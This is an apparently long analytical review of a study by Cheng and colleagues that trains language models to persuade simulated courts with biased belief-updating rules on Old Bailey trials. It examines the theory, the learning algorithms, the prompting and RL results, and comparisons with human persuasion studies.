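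De Clippel and Zhang also give a more natural example. An employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager, who must decide whether to start a venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. Success and failure are equally likely at the start. The manager chooses Bob once she puts the probability of success above 0.8, so Abe wants her to be optimistic, but not too optimistic. With a Bayesian manager, his best expected payoff is 0.25. If she instead gives a weight of 0.1 to her prior, the Bayesian probability of success can reach 0.83 before she switches to Bob, and his best expected payoff rises to 0.30.

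Both examples rely on a Sender who cares about the true state as well as the Receiver's action. The prosecutor cares only about the verdict, and de Clippel and Zhang show that Senders like him always do at least as well with a less conservative Receiver. He therefore does at least as well with a Bayesian judge as with any conservative one. Other pairs of updating rules may still have no ranking, even for such Senders.

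Cheng and colleagues use the ranking theorem to justify training on varied Receivers. They conclude that an AI system optimized for one assumed rule will "lack universal optimality guarantees" when people differ, because no rule dominates another across all persuasion problems. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which compares Receivers and not strategies. In the prosecutor's game, the Bayesian and conservative judges can be ranked, but the best scheme is different for each. The best scheme in this game is the same for an over-inferring judge with β = 2 and a base-rate neglecter with α = 0.5, even though those two can't be ranked across all games. The prosecution in Cheng and colleagues' own task also wants a conviction regardless of the truth, and some rankings do exist for tasks of that type.

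The changed payoff function supports the second premise, and Cheng and colleagues state that result too. It shows that the best scheme generally changes with the updating rule, but it doesn't show that this happens for every pair of rules or in every game.

### The best average

When a Sender doesn't know which rule a Receiver follows, "robust" can mean that he does well on average across a population, that he does tolerably against the worst Receiver he might meet, or that he learns which rule the Receiver follows and adjusts. The best scheme can depend on which of these he is aiming for.

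If a fraction q of judges are conservative (χ = 0.2) and the rest are Bayesian, the scheme with a target posterior of 0.5 wins convictions only from the Bayesians, so its average conviction rate is 0.6 × (1 − q). The scheme with a target of 0.55 wins convictions from both types at a rate of 6/11, or about 0.545. The two rates are equal when q = 1/11, so hedging with the higher target gives a higher average conviction rate when more than 1 judge in 11 is conservative.

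| Share of conservative judges | Aim for 0.5 | Aim for 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.545 |
| 5% | 0.570 | 0.545 |
| 1 in 11 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 20% | 0.480 | 0.545 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.545 |

De Clippel and Zhang show that the concave-curve method still finds the best scheme here if the Sender first averages his payoff at each Bayesian posterior over the updating rules he thinks the listener might use. With these two types, his average payoff steps up to 1 − q at a posterior of 0.5 and to 1 at 0.55.

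Mixed training optimizes for this kind of average, because each episode draws a Receiver at random and the algorithm raises the expected reward. The Sender's strategy therefore depends on the proportions in the mixture. If 5% of the training judges are conservative, the optimal Sender ignores them. If 20% are conservative in training but only 5% are in real courts, the Sender hedges too much and wins 54.5% of its cases, while a Sender trained only on Bayesians would win 57%.

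Training on a mixture doesn't guarantee that the Sender can persuade every judge either. The 0.55 scheme leaves no margin, so it never persuades a judge with χ = 0.3, who convicts only when the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.586. A mixture prevents this failure only if it includes judges who are at least as hard to convince, and enough of them to outweigh the convictions lost with easier judges.

### The best worst case

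A Sender who worries about the worst case would choose the 0.55 scheme no matter how rare conservative judges are, because it guarantees him 0.545, while aiming for 0.5 guarantees him nothing.

De Clippel and Zhang treat a version in which the Sender assumes only that the Receiver's posterior lies within some distance ε of the Bayesian one, without specifying her bias. He values each posterior by the action she might then take that is worst for him. The prosecutor therefore aims for the judge's threshold plus ε, which is again 0.55 when ε = 0.05.

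The same margin protects the prosecutor when the judge updates perfectly but doesn't always choose the better verdict. Suppose she might acquit whenever convicting is better by less than 0.1. Her gain from convicting is 2p − 1, so the prosecutor can rely on her to convict only if p is at least 0.55.

Pan and colleagues point to related research on quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but never certain. If the judge convicts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(2p − 1))), which rises smoothly with p and equals one half at p = 0.5, the scheme that aims for 0.5 wins about 30% of cases. The best scheme aims for about 0.62 and wins 44%. Aiming too low still loses the prosecutor many convictions, but not all of them. The prosecutor loses every case in the conservative example partly because that judge has a sharp threshold and no randomness in her decisions.

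Other work on robust persuasion assumes a Bayesian Receiver but leaves the Sender uncertain about something else. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) studies a Sender who doesn't know the Receiver's prior and evaluates each scheme under the prior that is worst for him. He hedges here too, and needs only two signals to do it. A hidden prior has the same practical effect as some biases. For example, if the judge's private prior is 0.26 and she updates by Bayes' rule, a report that would move someone from 0.3 to 0.5 moves her only to 0.45.

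A worst-case rule is useful only if the Sender can rule out Receivers who never update. Cheng and colleagues draw χ from a range that goes up to 1, where the Receiver never moves from her prior. If the prosecutor counts such a judge as possible, every scheme has the same worst case, zero, so the rule can't choose between them. Dworczak and Pavan (2021), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, offer a way to break such ties, though they designed it for uncertainty about the Receivers' other information and about how they will act. Their Sender first finds all the schemes with the best worst case, then picks among them using her best guess about the world. If the judge might never update, every scheme passes the first stage, and the Sender chooses using only her best guess.

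### Learning how the listener updates

Hedging lowers the prosecutor's chance of a conviction by about five percentage points when the judge is Bayesian. If he meets the same judge many times, he can avoid most of that loss by learning her bias. Pan and colleagues work out how to do this for a conservative Receiver whose χ is fixed but unknown.

In the model, the Sender knows the prior and both players' payoffs. In each of T rounds, he commits to a scheme, a new state is drawn at random, and he sees only the Receiver's action. His regret is the total payoff he gives up compared with a Sender who knew χ from the start. In the prosecutor's game, he learns only from "guilty" reports, because every judge he can persuade acquits after an "innocent" report.

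An obvious method is binary search, in which the prosecutor tests the midpoint of the range of possible biases, discards half the range after each informative verdict, and repeats. Its weakness is that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If he aims too high, he still gets his conviction but uses "guilty" reports a little less often than he could, whereas if he aims too low, he loses the case. A shopkeeper testing prices has the same problem, since a price that is too low gives up a few pence but one that is too high loses the sale.

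Pan and colleagues' Safe Exploration algorithm starts on the safe side of the threshold and moves towards it in equal steps. When the judge refuses to convict, or the steps reach the end of the range, the algorithm goes back to the last safe point and squares the step size, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256. The prosecutor works with 1 − χ, the weight the judge gives to the Bayesian posterior, which is 0.8 for a judge with χ = 0.2.

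1. The lowest weight at which persuasion is possible is 0.286, so the range is 0.286 to 1. A step of 1/2 brings the prosecutor to 0.786. He aims for a posterior of 0.555, and the judge convicts.
2. Steps of 1/2 and then 1/4 would take him past 1, so he reduces the step to 1/16. He tries 0.848, which means aiming for 0.536. The judge acquits, and he now knows that her weight is between 0.786 and 0.848.
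3. With steps of 1/256 she convicts three times and then acquits. Her weight must be between 0.797 and 0.801.

By then the prosecutor has used six "guilty" reports and wasted two of them, which takes about eleven trials on average. If he commits to the last safe scheme, his conviction rate is within 0.001 of the best possible.

Over T rounds, binary search has regret of order log T, and Safe Exploration has regret of order log log T, which grows much more slowly. For a million rounds, log T is about 20 in base 2, and log log T is about 4.3. Safe Exploration needs at most six phases for that many rounds and makes at most one overly aggressive probe in each. Pan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, which depends on the game.

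They extend the result to any finite number of states and actions, provided one action is clearly best at the prior. A single threshold no longer exists, because the region of posteriors that leads to each action shifts with the bias. The extended algorithm therefore starts with a quick search that ignores losses, since schemes that are safe for a wide range of biases can rule out useful actions.

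The guarantee requires that the Sender face the same Receiver repeatedly and that the Receiver's bias be stable and have a known form. Cheng and colleagues' Sender faces each court for only one trial of three rounds. The experiments with urns and bingo cages also suggest that a person's updating rule changes with the evidence. If the prior is unknown as well as the bias, regret of order log log T is still possible in games with two states and two actions, such as the prosecutor's. For the general problem, Pan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log T. They leave open whether any algorithm achieves that rate, and what happens with other updating rules or with noisy feedback.

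The prosecutor would learn considerably faster if he heard the judge's probability as well as her verdict. Suppose she says 0.46 after a report that would take a Bayesian to 0.5. If he knows that she is conservative, he can calculate χ = 0.2 from this answer. But an under-inferring judge with β = 0.81 would give the same answer. If he mistakes a conservative judge for an under-inferring one, he will aim for a Bayesian posterior of 0.549 instead of 0.55, her belief will stop just short of 0.5, and she will acquit every time.

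## Making language models behave like people with a given bias

The third premise behind mixed training is that a language model can play people with different biases. A simulated court told to under-infer must actually do so, and by roughly the right amount. It must also resemble somebody real, which is a separate requirement because a model can perfectly follow a formula that doesn't describe how anyone behaves.

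### The Old Bailey trials

Cheng and colleagues test both points on the Old Bailey records, which cover nearly 200,000 trials. Most trials were short, lawyers rarely took part, and much of the text is testimony. In January 1800, for example, George Gowens stood trial for knocking Ann Griffiths down and tearing a twenty-shilling note from her hand. Griffiths swore to it, and a neighbour had seen the blows and a piece of paper. But an officer testified that Gowens had come to him with a badly cut head and that Griffiths was too drunk to attend the hearing that evening, and the jury acquitted Gowens.

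Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro turns each transcript into 8 to 25 pieces of evidence, each one to three sentences long. It rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each piece supports the prosecution and how strongly it supports the defence. It also notes which pieces are causally linked and which repeat another. These ratings later determine the "true" posterior for a trial, which is treated as the correct answer, because nobody can measure how likely Griffiths was to be drunk if Gowens was guilty.

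To check the ratings, Cheng and colleagues hired 35 crowdworkers, who reviewed 435 pieces of evidence from 35 cases. The workers saw Gemini's ratings and moved sliders where they disagreed, adjusting the ratings for 229 pieces. The original and adjusted strengths correlated at 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence, which the researchers describe as high agreement. Agreement would probably have been lower if the workers had rated the evidence without seeing Gemini's numbers, because every rating they left alone counts as perfect agreement. The workers rated the annotations' quality 4.63 out of 7 on average, a little above the midpoint.

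### Putting the equation in the prompt

The easiest way to give a model a bias is to tell it the formula. Cheng and colleagues call this Equation-to-Behavior Prompting. The Receiver's instructions state the updating rule and describe the bias in words. In these tests, a program, rather than a model, acts as the Sender and shows the court a third of the evidence in each of three rounds, without Gemini's ratings. The court replies with a probability of guilt and a verdict.

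Each trial runs in two orders. The prosecution order starts with the most incriminating evidence, and the defence order reverses this. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended the first round with a vote to convict, with the defence order first and the prosecution order second.

| Model | Bayes' rule | Affine, χ = 0.5 | Motivated | Over-inference, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 / 87 | 3 / 26 | 15 / 77 | 40 / 88 |
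| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 / 87 | 5 / 37 | 17 / 53 | 58 / 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 / 56 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 22 | 41 / 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56 / 94 | 50 / 98 | 47 / 91 | 70 / 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 / 85 | 5 / 47 | 51 / 96 | 59 / 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 / 47 | 9 / 41 | 37 / 51 | 54 / 74 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude from results like these that large models can follow the rules accurately and small ones cannot. The biases seem to go in the right direction for the first three models, which convict much less often than their Bayesian versions under affine distortion and at least as often under over-inference.

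But these differences do not follow from the formulas. Suppose the court starts at 0.5 and convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. If a Bayesian would reach 0.7, affine distortion gives 0.6 and over-inference gives 0.84, and the court convicts in all three cases. Motivated updating also leaves the belief on the same side of 0.5 as the Bayesian's. A court that applied the formulas perfectly would therefore convict in the same trials under all four rules, and the pair of numbers in each row of the table would be the same for every rule.

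The courts may convict only when the probability of guilt is clearly above 0.5. If a court needs 0.7 to convict, the Bayesian posterior has to reach 0.9 under affine distortion but only 0.6 under over-inference, which fits the pattern. However, Cheng and colleagues find that the strongest models switch from acquittal to conviction sharply and at a stable belief, as they should if wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, which would put the switch near 0.5.

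The wording of the prompts may matter more. The court reads in the affine prompt that its prior "leans towards non-guilty", although the case file gives guilt and innocence equal probability. With a private prior of 0.3, the court would need a Bayesian posterior of 0.7 to convict, so this wording could account for much of the fall in convictions. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have ignored the bias, since it convicts at nearly the same rates under affine and Bayesian instructions, but those rates are also close to what the affine formula implies with a prior of 0.5.

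A different problem with the motivated prompt is that it reverses the role of χ, which is the weight on the prior in the paper's equation but the weight on the Bayesian posterior in the prompt. Under the prompt, the court is supposed to barely move on weak evidence and move a lot on strong evidence. Since χ in these tests rises steeply with the strength of the prosecution evidence, the equation describes a court that resists strong cases, whereas the prompt describes one that resists weak cases. Given this prompt, Llama-3.3-70B convicted more often than under Bayesian instructions and GPT-5 convicted less often, and it is hard to say which of them followed the instructions.

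Reported probabilities are a better test than verdicts, because the rules do give different probabilities. Cheng and colleagues compare models' reported probabilities with Bayesian posteriors computed from Gemini's ratings of the evidence, using trials in which the pieces of evidence are roughly independent. The correlation is moderate for the larger models and weaker for the smaller ones. Some of the gap may arise because the models weigh the evidence differently from Gemini, not because they fail to apply Bayes' rule.

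### Order effects under Bayesian instructions

The first-round figures cannot show whether order matters, since the two courts have seen different evidence by then. After the third round they have seen the same evidence, so two Bayesian courts should agree.

Cheng and colleagues find that models of all sizes still convict more often in the prosecution order, even though the Bayesian prompt explicitly forbids this. The prompt also includes a scripted reply that commits the model to combining all the evidence into one summary, as if it had arrived at once, and checking whether a different order would change its answer. The researchers attribute the effect to primacy, meaning that once early evidence has made the court lean one way, the court discounts weaker evidence that arrives later.

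Human jurors are sensitive to order too, so this failure may make the simulated court more lifelike. It also makes the training methods harder to compare. Bayesian-only training is supposed to pair the Sender with a listener unaffected by the order of the evidence, but the actual listener probably rewards a strong opening.

Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the six models, has the more basic weakness of responding much less to the strength of the evidence. When the models are told to use Bayesian reasoning, replacing the weakest third of the evidence with the strongest third raises Llama-3.1-8B's conviction rate by 16 percentage points and GPT-5's by 65. Smaller models' verdicts also depend less consistently on the probabilities they have just stated.

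### Training on the correct posterior

Cheng and colleagues then train small models to follow the rules by reinforcement learning, a method they call Equation-to-Behavior RL. The Receiver is now the model that learns. In each episode, the program picks an updating rule and its parameters, computes the correct posterior μ*, and compares it with the Receiver's stated belief μ:

reward = 1 − |μ − μ*|

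A court that answers 0.7 when the rule gives 0.6 receives a reward of 0.9. Training uses only trials with roughly independent evidence, so that the program can multiply the likelihood ratios. The models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each train for 500 steps with GRPO.

In one printed example, Henry Mankin is accused of stealing marked shillings from his roommate, John Hartman. The language model has to learn to respond like a court that follows Grether's model with β = 0.304, so it should react weakly to all the evidence. The court first hears that Hartman thought he lived in a "thieving house" and was careful with his money, then that Hartman had left Mankin alone with the coins, and finally that Mankin claimed to have received them as change.

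| Stated probability of guilt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen before training | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Qwen after training | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The correct answers imply likelihood ratios of 1.5, 4 and 0.375 for the three statements. They also imply that the program applies the rule once to all the evidence so far, starting from 0.5. If it computes every target this way, the exponent α never affects a reward, so the Grether Receivers differ only in β.

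Before training, Qwen overreacts to the first statement, although it was told to underreact. In the third round it calculates a probability of 0.95 and then reports 0.05. After training, it gets the first round nearly right. In the second it applies the correct formula to a likelihood ratio of 9 but calculates 0.1 to the power 0.304 as 0.079 instead of 0.497. With correct arithmetic it would have reached 0.66, close to the target. In the third round it treats Mankin's innocent explanation as evidence of guilt.

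The Receiver therefore needs three skills: judging the evidence as Gemini does, choosing the right formula and doing the arithmetic. A higher reward could come from improvement in any of them. Some results suggest that the models learn Gemini's judgments. Cheng and colleagues tested them on trials with non-independent evidence, where no exact answer exists, and compared their posteriors with Gemini's. The correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for Llama, from 0.16 to 0.28 for Qwen and from about zero to 0.47 for Mistral. The researchers leave open whether Gemini's updating is accurate in these cases.

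### How far the trained models generalize

The paper's main result is a 26.5% reduction in error on parameter values outside the training distribution, averaged over Llama (26%), Qwen (36%) and Mistral (17%). The table shows the average distance from the correct posterior before and after mixed training.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated updating | 0.178 → 0.076 | 0.153 → 0.066 | 0.159 → 0.241 |
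| Affine distortion | 0.206 → 0.175 | 0.273 → 0.131 | 0.366 → 0.199 |
| Grether's model | 0.321 → 0.274 | 0.375 → 0.313 | 0.335 → 0.256 |
| All three | 0.237 → 0.175 | 0.266 → 0.170 | 0.280 → 0.232 |

Training reduces eight of the nine errors. It increases Mistral's error on motivated updating, and the confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

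"Outside the training distribution" is misleading, though, because only about a third of the test cases use values outside the training ranges. Those ranges are 0 to 2 for both of Grether's exponents and 0.5 to 1 for χ. The test values are 0.1 to 0.4 and 1.6 to 2 for the exponents, and 0.01 to 0.08 and 0.92 to 0.99 for χ. All 50 of the Grether cases and about half of the 100 others therefore fall inside the training ranges.

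The remaining errors are also large. On the affine and motivated cases, the correct answer differs from 0.5 by 1 − χ times the distance between the Bayesian posterior and 0.5. That distance is at most 0.5, and 1 − χ averages about 0.5 across the test values of χ, so a model that ignored the evidence and always answered 0.5 would be off by at most about 0.25 on average. Mistral's error of 0.241 on motivated updating is barely below that limit. Cheng and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how many of the trained models would beat it.

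A second experiment trains the models only on Grether's model, with exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, then tests them on other rules.

| Rule tested | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.372 → 0.192 | 0.313 → 0.216 | 0.301 → 0.075 |
| Affine distortion | 0.235 → 0.225 | 0.264 → 0.268 | 0.284 → 0.207 |
| Motivated updating | 0.190 → 0.260 | 0.203 → 0.262 | 0.184 → 0.267 |

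The average error falls for all three models, but almost all of the gain comes from Bayes' rule, which is Grether's model with both exponents at 1, the middle of the training range. Without Bayes' rule, the average error rises for Llama and Qwen and stays about the same for Mistral. All three models get worse at motivated updating. Cheng and colleagues explain that this is because motivated updating is the least similar of the three rules to Grether's model, and they reasonably conclude that training has to cover several families.

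After mixed training, the models also improved on three rules that were absent from training. Errors fell for all three models on every rule, for example from 0.459 to 0.180 for Llama on correlation neglect. Two of the rules overlap with the training, however. The tested version of divisible updating coincides with Grether's model, and correlation neglect treats all evidence as independent, which is how the program computed the Bayesian posterior throughout training. The third rule, a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.5, was new, and errors on it fell by 33% for Llama, 13% for Qwen and 24% for Mistral.

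### The court that Senders train against

Cheng and colleagues train their Senders with GPT-5-mini playing the court, not any of these trained Receivers. GPT-5-mini gets equation prompts but no further training, and it was not among the six models in the prompting tests. The belief changes in the Sender experiments are an indirect check on whether it follows these prompts.

Under affine distortion with a prior of 0.5, the belief change can be at most (1 − χ)/2. Since χ is uniform between 0.5 and 1, the average change over many trials cannot exceed about 0.125. Against the six trained Senders, the beliefs of GPT-5-mini's affine courts changed by 0.25 to 0.29 on average, about twice the limit. Those of its motivated courts changed by 0.30 to 0.48. Their limit is also 0.125 under the paper's equation, or 0.375 if χ is the weight on the Bayesian posterior, as in the prompt. Four of these six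 averages exceed 0.375.

GPT-5-mini therefore produces different kinds of listener, but they don't match the equations. Its affine courts are much harder to persuade than its Bayesian ones, which moved by 0.43 to 0.50, but they still move far more than they should. A Sender that trains on them practices against varied listeners, but not against ones as stubborn as the equations specify.

### Real verdicts from 446 sessions

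Cheng and colleagues also ask whether an equation helps a model reproduce the decisions of real courts. They use the cheaper Gemini-3.0-Flash to rate the evidence and record the verdicts in all 446 sessions in their dataset, which cover 56,623 cases. For each session, they estimate α, β and a threshold τ, the probability of guilt above which the court convicts.

Verdicts alone may not reveal these three numbers. If μ₀ is the prior and LR is the likelihood ratio of all the evidence, the court convicts when:

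β ln LR + α ln(μ₀/(1 − μ₀)) ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ))

The description of the fit omits the prior, but it was probably 0.5, as in all but one of the paper's other experiments. At 0.5, the term with α is zero, so the predicted verdicts are the same for every α, and α cannot be estimated from any amount of data. Estimating it requires a prior that varies between cases. With any other fixed prior, a change in α has the same effect as a change in τ, because both only shift the threshold that the evidence must meet. Grether could separate the weight on the prior from the weight on the evidence because he gave his subjects three different priors.

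There is a similar difficulty with β. A court with β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 convicts when the likelihood ratio reaches 2.25, and so does a Bayesian court with a threshold of 0.69. Assumptions about how randomly courts err could distinguish the two courts, but the result would then depend on those assumptions. The fit therefore gives a usable estimate of how much evidence a session required, but weak support for the claim that the session had a particular bias.

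A session also involves more than one decision-maker. The average session contains 127 cases, and the phrase "the first Middlesex jury" in the record of Gowens's trial suggests that other juries sat too. Cheng and colleagues call the estimates the judge's, but juries delivered the verdicts.

After making the estimates, the researchers picked 10 sessions at random and compared equation prompts with persona prompts, which describe a character in ordinary language. The four personas cover each combination of high or low α and high or low β. The persona for high α and high β is a "volatile, high-conviction decision-maker" who clings to first impressions and overreacts to news. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the real one.

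| Model | Equation prompt | Persona prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.2% | 71.1% | +9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.6% | 64.2% | +6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.3% | 67.0% | +5.4 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 66.9% | 62.1% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 73.6% | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.8% | 79.6% | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 57.0% | −2.1 |

Equation prompts work better than persona prompts for five models and slightly worse for the two Llamas. Llama-3.3-70B with a persona prompt does better than every other model except Claude with an equation prompt. Cheng and colleagues note that the two methods are complementary, and their equation prompts already include some description in words.

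The comparison between the equation and persona prompts is uneven. If α is arbitrary, the equation prompt is unaffected, because α cancels in the calculation. The persona prompt, however, turns the same arbitrary number into a paragraph about how strongly the court holds to its first impressions, which could easily mislead the model. The equation prompt also gives an exact β, estimated from the session's own verdicts, while the persona prompt indicates only whether β is high or low. The researchers do not describe setting any cases aside for testing, so β may have been estimated from the same verdicts the model was asked to predict. Gemini-3.0-Flash also had access to each verdict, which could have influenced its ratings of the evidence.

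A match rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If three-quarters of the defendants in those sessions were convicted, a program that convicted everyone would match 75% of verdicts, which is higher than most of the match rates in the table. Cheng and colleagues do not report the conviction rate or the match rate of a model with no bias instructions.

### How real people differ from simulated ones

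Without instructions to be biased, language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with a large dataset of human decisions. The models made this error both when they predicted people's choices and when they simulated people. People make the same mistake about each other, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how we expect others to behave rather than how they do behave. This is another reason to distrust realism ratings, since a crowdworker may approve of a simulated listener's reaction because it matches how she thinks a sensible person would react.

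Using more capable models may not fix this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Persuasion training depends on beliefs, so the newest models may need the most adjustment to behave like biased listeners.

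Simulated people are also too alike and too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested 31 simulated users and 451 people with the same agent on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulated users behaved more uniformly, volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. Many of the simulated users also rated the agent more favourably than people did. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of models are also more cooperative and more homogeneous than human society. An equation prompt can vary how a court weighs evidence, but the same model, GPT-5-mini, plays every court, and its conversational style may not vary much.

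The study most similar to the persuasion game is *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then discussed it with GPT-5, which argued against their position. They rated the claim again after each of GPT-5's messages, so the researchers could see when a belief moved and how far.

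Of the 84 participants, 44 barely changed their opinions, with an average shift of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 shifted by 0.44 on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. Cheng's mixture contains far fewer listeners who barely move. Two of its five families draw χ between 0.5 and 1, and a χ above 0.9 limits the shift to 0.05. Listeners with a χ that high make up about 8% of the mixture, and a few Grether Receivers with a β near zero also barely move. The proportions need not match, because opinions about social media differ from verdicts on theft, but a gap between 8% and 52% suggests that the mixture has too few people who resist persuasion.

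Moore and colleagues then tested three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model that was given its starting belief. The second was the same, but its prompt also described how that belief depended on related ones, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. In the third, which used the same structure, the language model split each message into separate claims and rated their direction and strength. A program, rather than the model, then updated a small network of probabilities, and the model wrote a reply to fit the result.

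| | Ordinary model | Structure in the prompt | Program updates beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0–100 (real people: 80.0) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 |
| Extra movement from bare assertion | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 |

The last row compares GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeats a sentence stating that the claim is true or false. Both listeners without the program changed their beliefs more in response to the repeated sentence than to the arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary model's belief was 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments and 0.92 after the repeated sentence. A Sender trained against such a listener would learn to repeat its claim instead of arguing for it.

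The choice of listener also changed which persuader ranked highest. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading models and the repeated sentence against each listener. The repeated sentence came second when the listener was the ordinary model, first when it was the model with the structure in its prompt, and last when it was the model with the program.

Describing the belief structure in the prompt therefore did not help, and it worsened results on two of the three measures. Equation prompts may also fail, although the prompts tested here described connections between beliefs, not an updating rule, and the models ran without extended reasoning. The result also suggests correcting Qwen's mistake in Mankin's trial by having a program raise 0.1 to the power 0.304, which it can do without error, and leaving the language model to judge the evidence and write the reply.

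The evidence that the third listener resembles people is weaker than its score suggests. Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave the human-likeness scores, and its scores may reflect the expectations that Liu and colleagues describe. In a stricter test, Moore and colleagues started each simulated listener from a real participant's beliefs and measured how far it ended from real outcomes. The error was 0.143 with the program and 0.145 for both the version with the structure in the prompt and the ordinary model. The test covered a single claim with 76 participants, and the researchers treat it as a pilot result. All three simulations had slightly lower error than predicting one participant from another with similar starting beliefs, which gave 0.151. However, individuals vary so much that an average guess can also predict a person better than another person does.

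Simulated people may be most useful alongside data from real ones. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) collected 87,000 human decisions in a game where an artificial expert tries to persuade someone to accept a hotel by choosing which review to show them. The person gains only if the hotel turns out to be good. The researchers trained a model to predict people's choices when facing one set of experts, then tested it on people who had faced different ones. Adding simulated decision-makers to the training data improved accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases.

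People in that game meet the same expert over several rounds, so they can learn whether to trust its recommendations. None of the five rules in Cheng's mixture allows for such learning. A simulated court with a fixed β gives the prosecutor's third argument the same weight as the first, even if the second turned out to be misleading.

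## Bayesian-only and mixed training compared

The main evidence that varied training makes a better Sender is an experiment in the appendix of Cheng and colleagues' paper. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as prosecutors in the Old Bailey game, once against only Bayesian courts and once against the mixture, in which all five families of rules were equally likely. Both conditions used the same 1,102 trials, 100 training steps and GPT-5-mini as the court, so the court's instructions were the only intended difference.

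Each Sender then played 100 test games against courts drawn from the mixture. This favours the mixed-trained Senders, because they had trained on all five kinds of court and the others on only one. The test courts differ from the training mixture only in λ, the strength of the bias in explanation-based courts, which goes up to 20 instead of 10.

It is unclear whether the test trials were new to the Senders. Cheng and colleagues call the test set held out, but also say they trained on all 1,102 trials. If the test trials came from that set, the Senders had probably argued many of them before. This wouldn't favor either condition, but the results wouldn't measure how well either kind of Sender argues a new case.

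### How much of the gain comes from mixing

The table shows the average belief change, with 95% confidence intervals for the trained Senders.

| Sender | Untrained | Bayesian-only | Mixed | Gain from Bayesian-only training | Extra gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 ± 0.016 | 0.455 ± 0.010 | +0.120 | +0.049 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 ± 0.015 | 0.443 ± 0.012 | +0.049 | +0.046 |
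| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 ± 0.017 | 0.456 ± 0.014 | +0.084 | +0.011 |

Averaged over the three models, training against Bayesian courts adds 0.084 and mixing adds another 0.035. About 70% of the improvement over the untrained models therefore comes from training without any variety in the courts.

The extra gain from mixing is clear for Llama and Qwen, whose intervals for the two conditions don't overlap. Mistral's intervals overlap, and its difference of 0.011 could easily be chance. The intervals may also understate the uncertainty, because they seem to describe variation between test games, while training the same model twice can produce different Senders. Cheng and colleagues ran the training twice and plotted the average reward of the two runs, but they didn't report separate test results for each.

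The benefit of mixed training looks larger when measured by the court's remaining doubt. With Llama, the court's average final probability of innocence falls from 0.094 after Bayesian-only training to 0.045 after mixed training, or by about half. It falls from 0.103 to 0.057 with Qwen and from 0.055 to 0.044 with Mistral. This may not change many verdicts, because a court that puts guilt at 0.91 will usually convict, just as it would at 0.955. The paper gives no conviction rates for this experiment.

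Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini play the prosecutor without any training for the task, and its average belief change was 0.406. All three mixed-trained Senders scored higher, which the researchers credit to training on diverse courts. But Bayesian-only Mistral also scored higher, at 0.445, and Bayesian-only Llama matched GPT-5-mini, so small models can evidently reach that level without mixed training.

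### Results by updating rule

The next table breaks the results down by the rule in the court's instructions. Each cell shows the belief change after Bayesian-only training, followed by the change after mixed training.

| Court's rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.454 → 0.491 | 0.431 → 0.493 | 0.500 → 0.476 | +0.025 |
| Motivated updating | 0.379 → 0.446 | 0.303 → 0.410 | 0.346 → 0.482 | +0.103 |
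| Affine distortion | 0.256 → 0.281 | 0.246 → 0.289 | 0.279 → 0.283 | +0.024 |
| Grether's model | 0.434 → 0.496 | 0.426 → 0.498 | 0.500 → 0.446 | +0.027 |
| Explanation-based | 0.447 → 0.500 | 0.472 → 0.464 | 0.500 → 0.500 | +0.015 |

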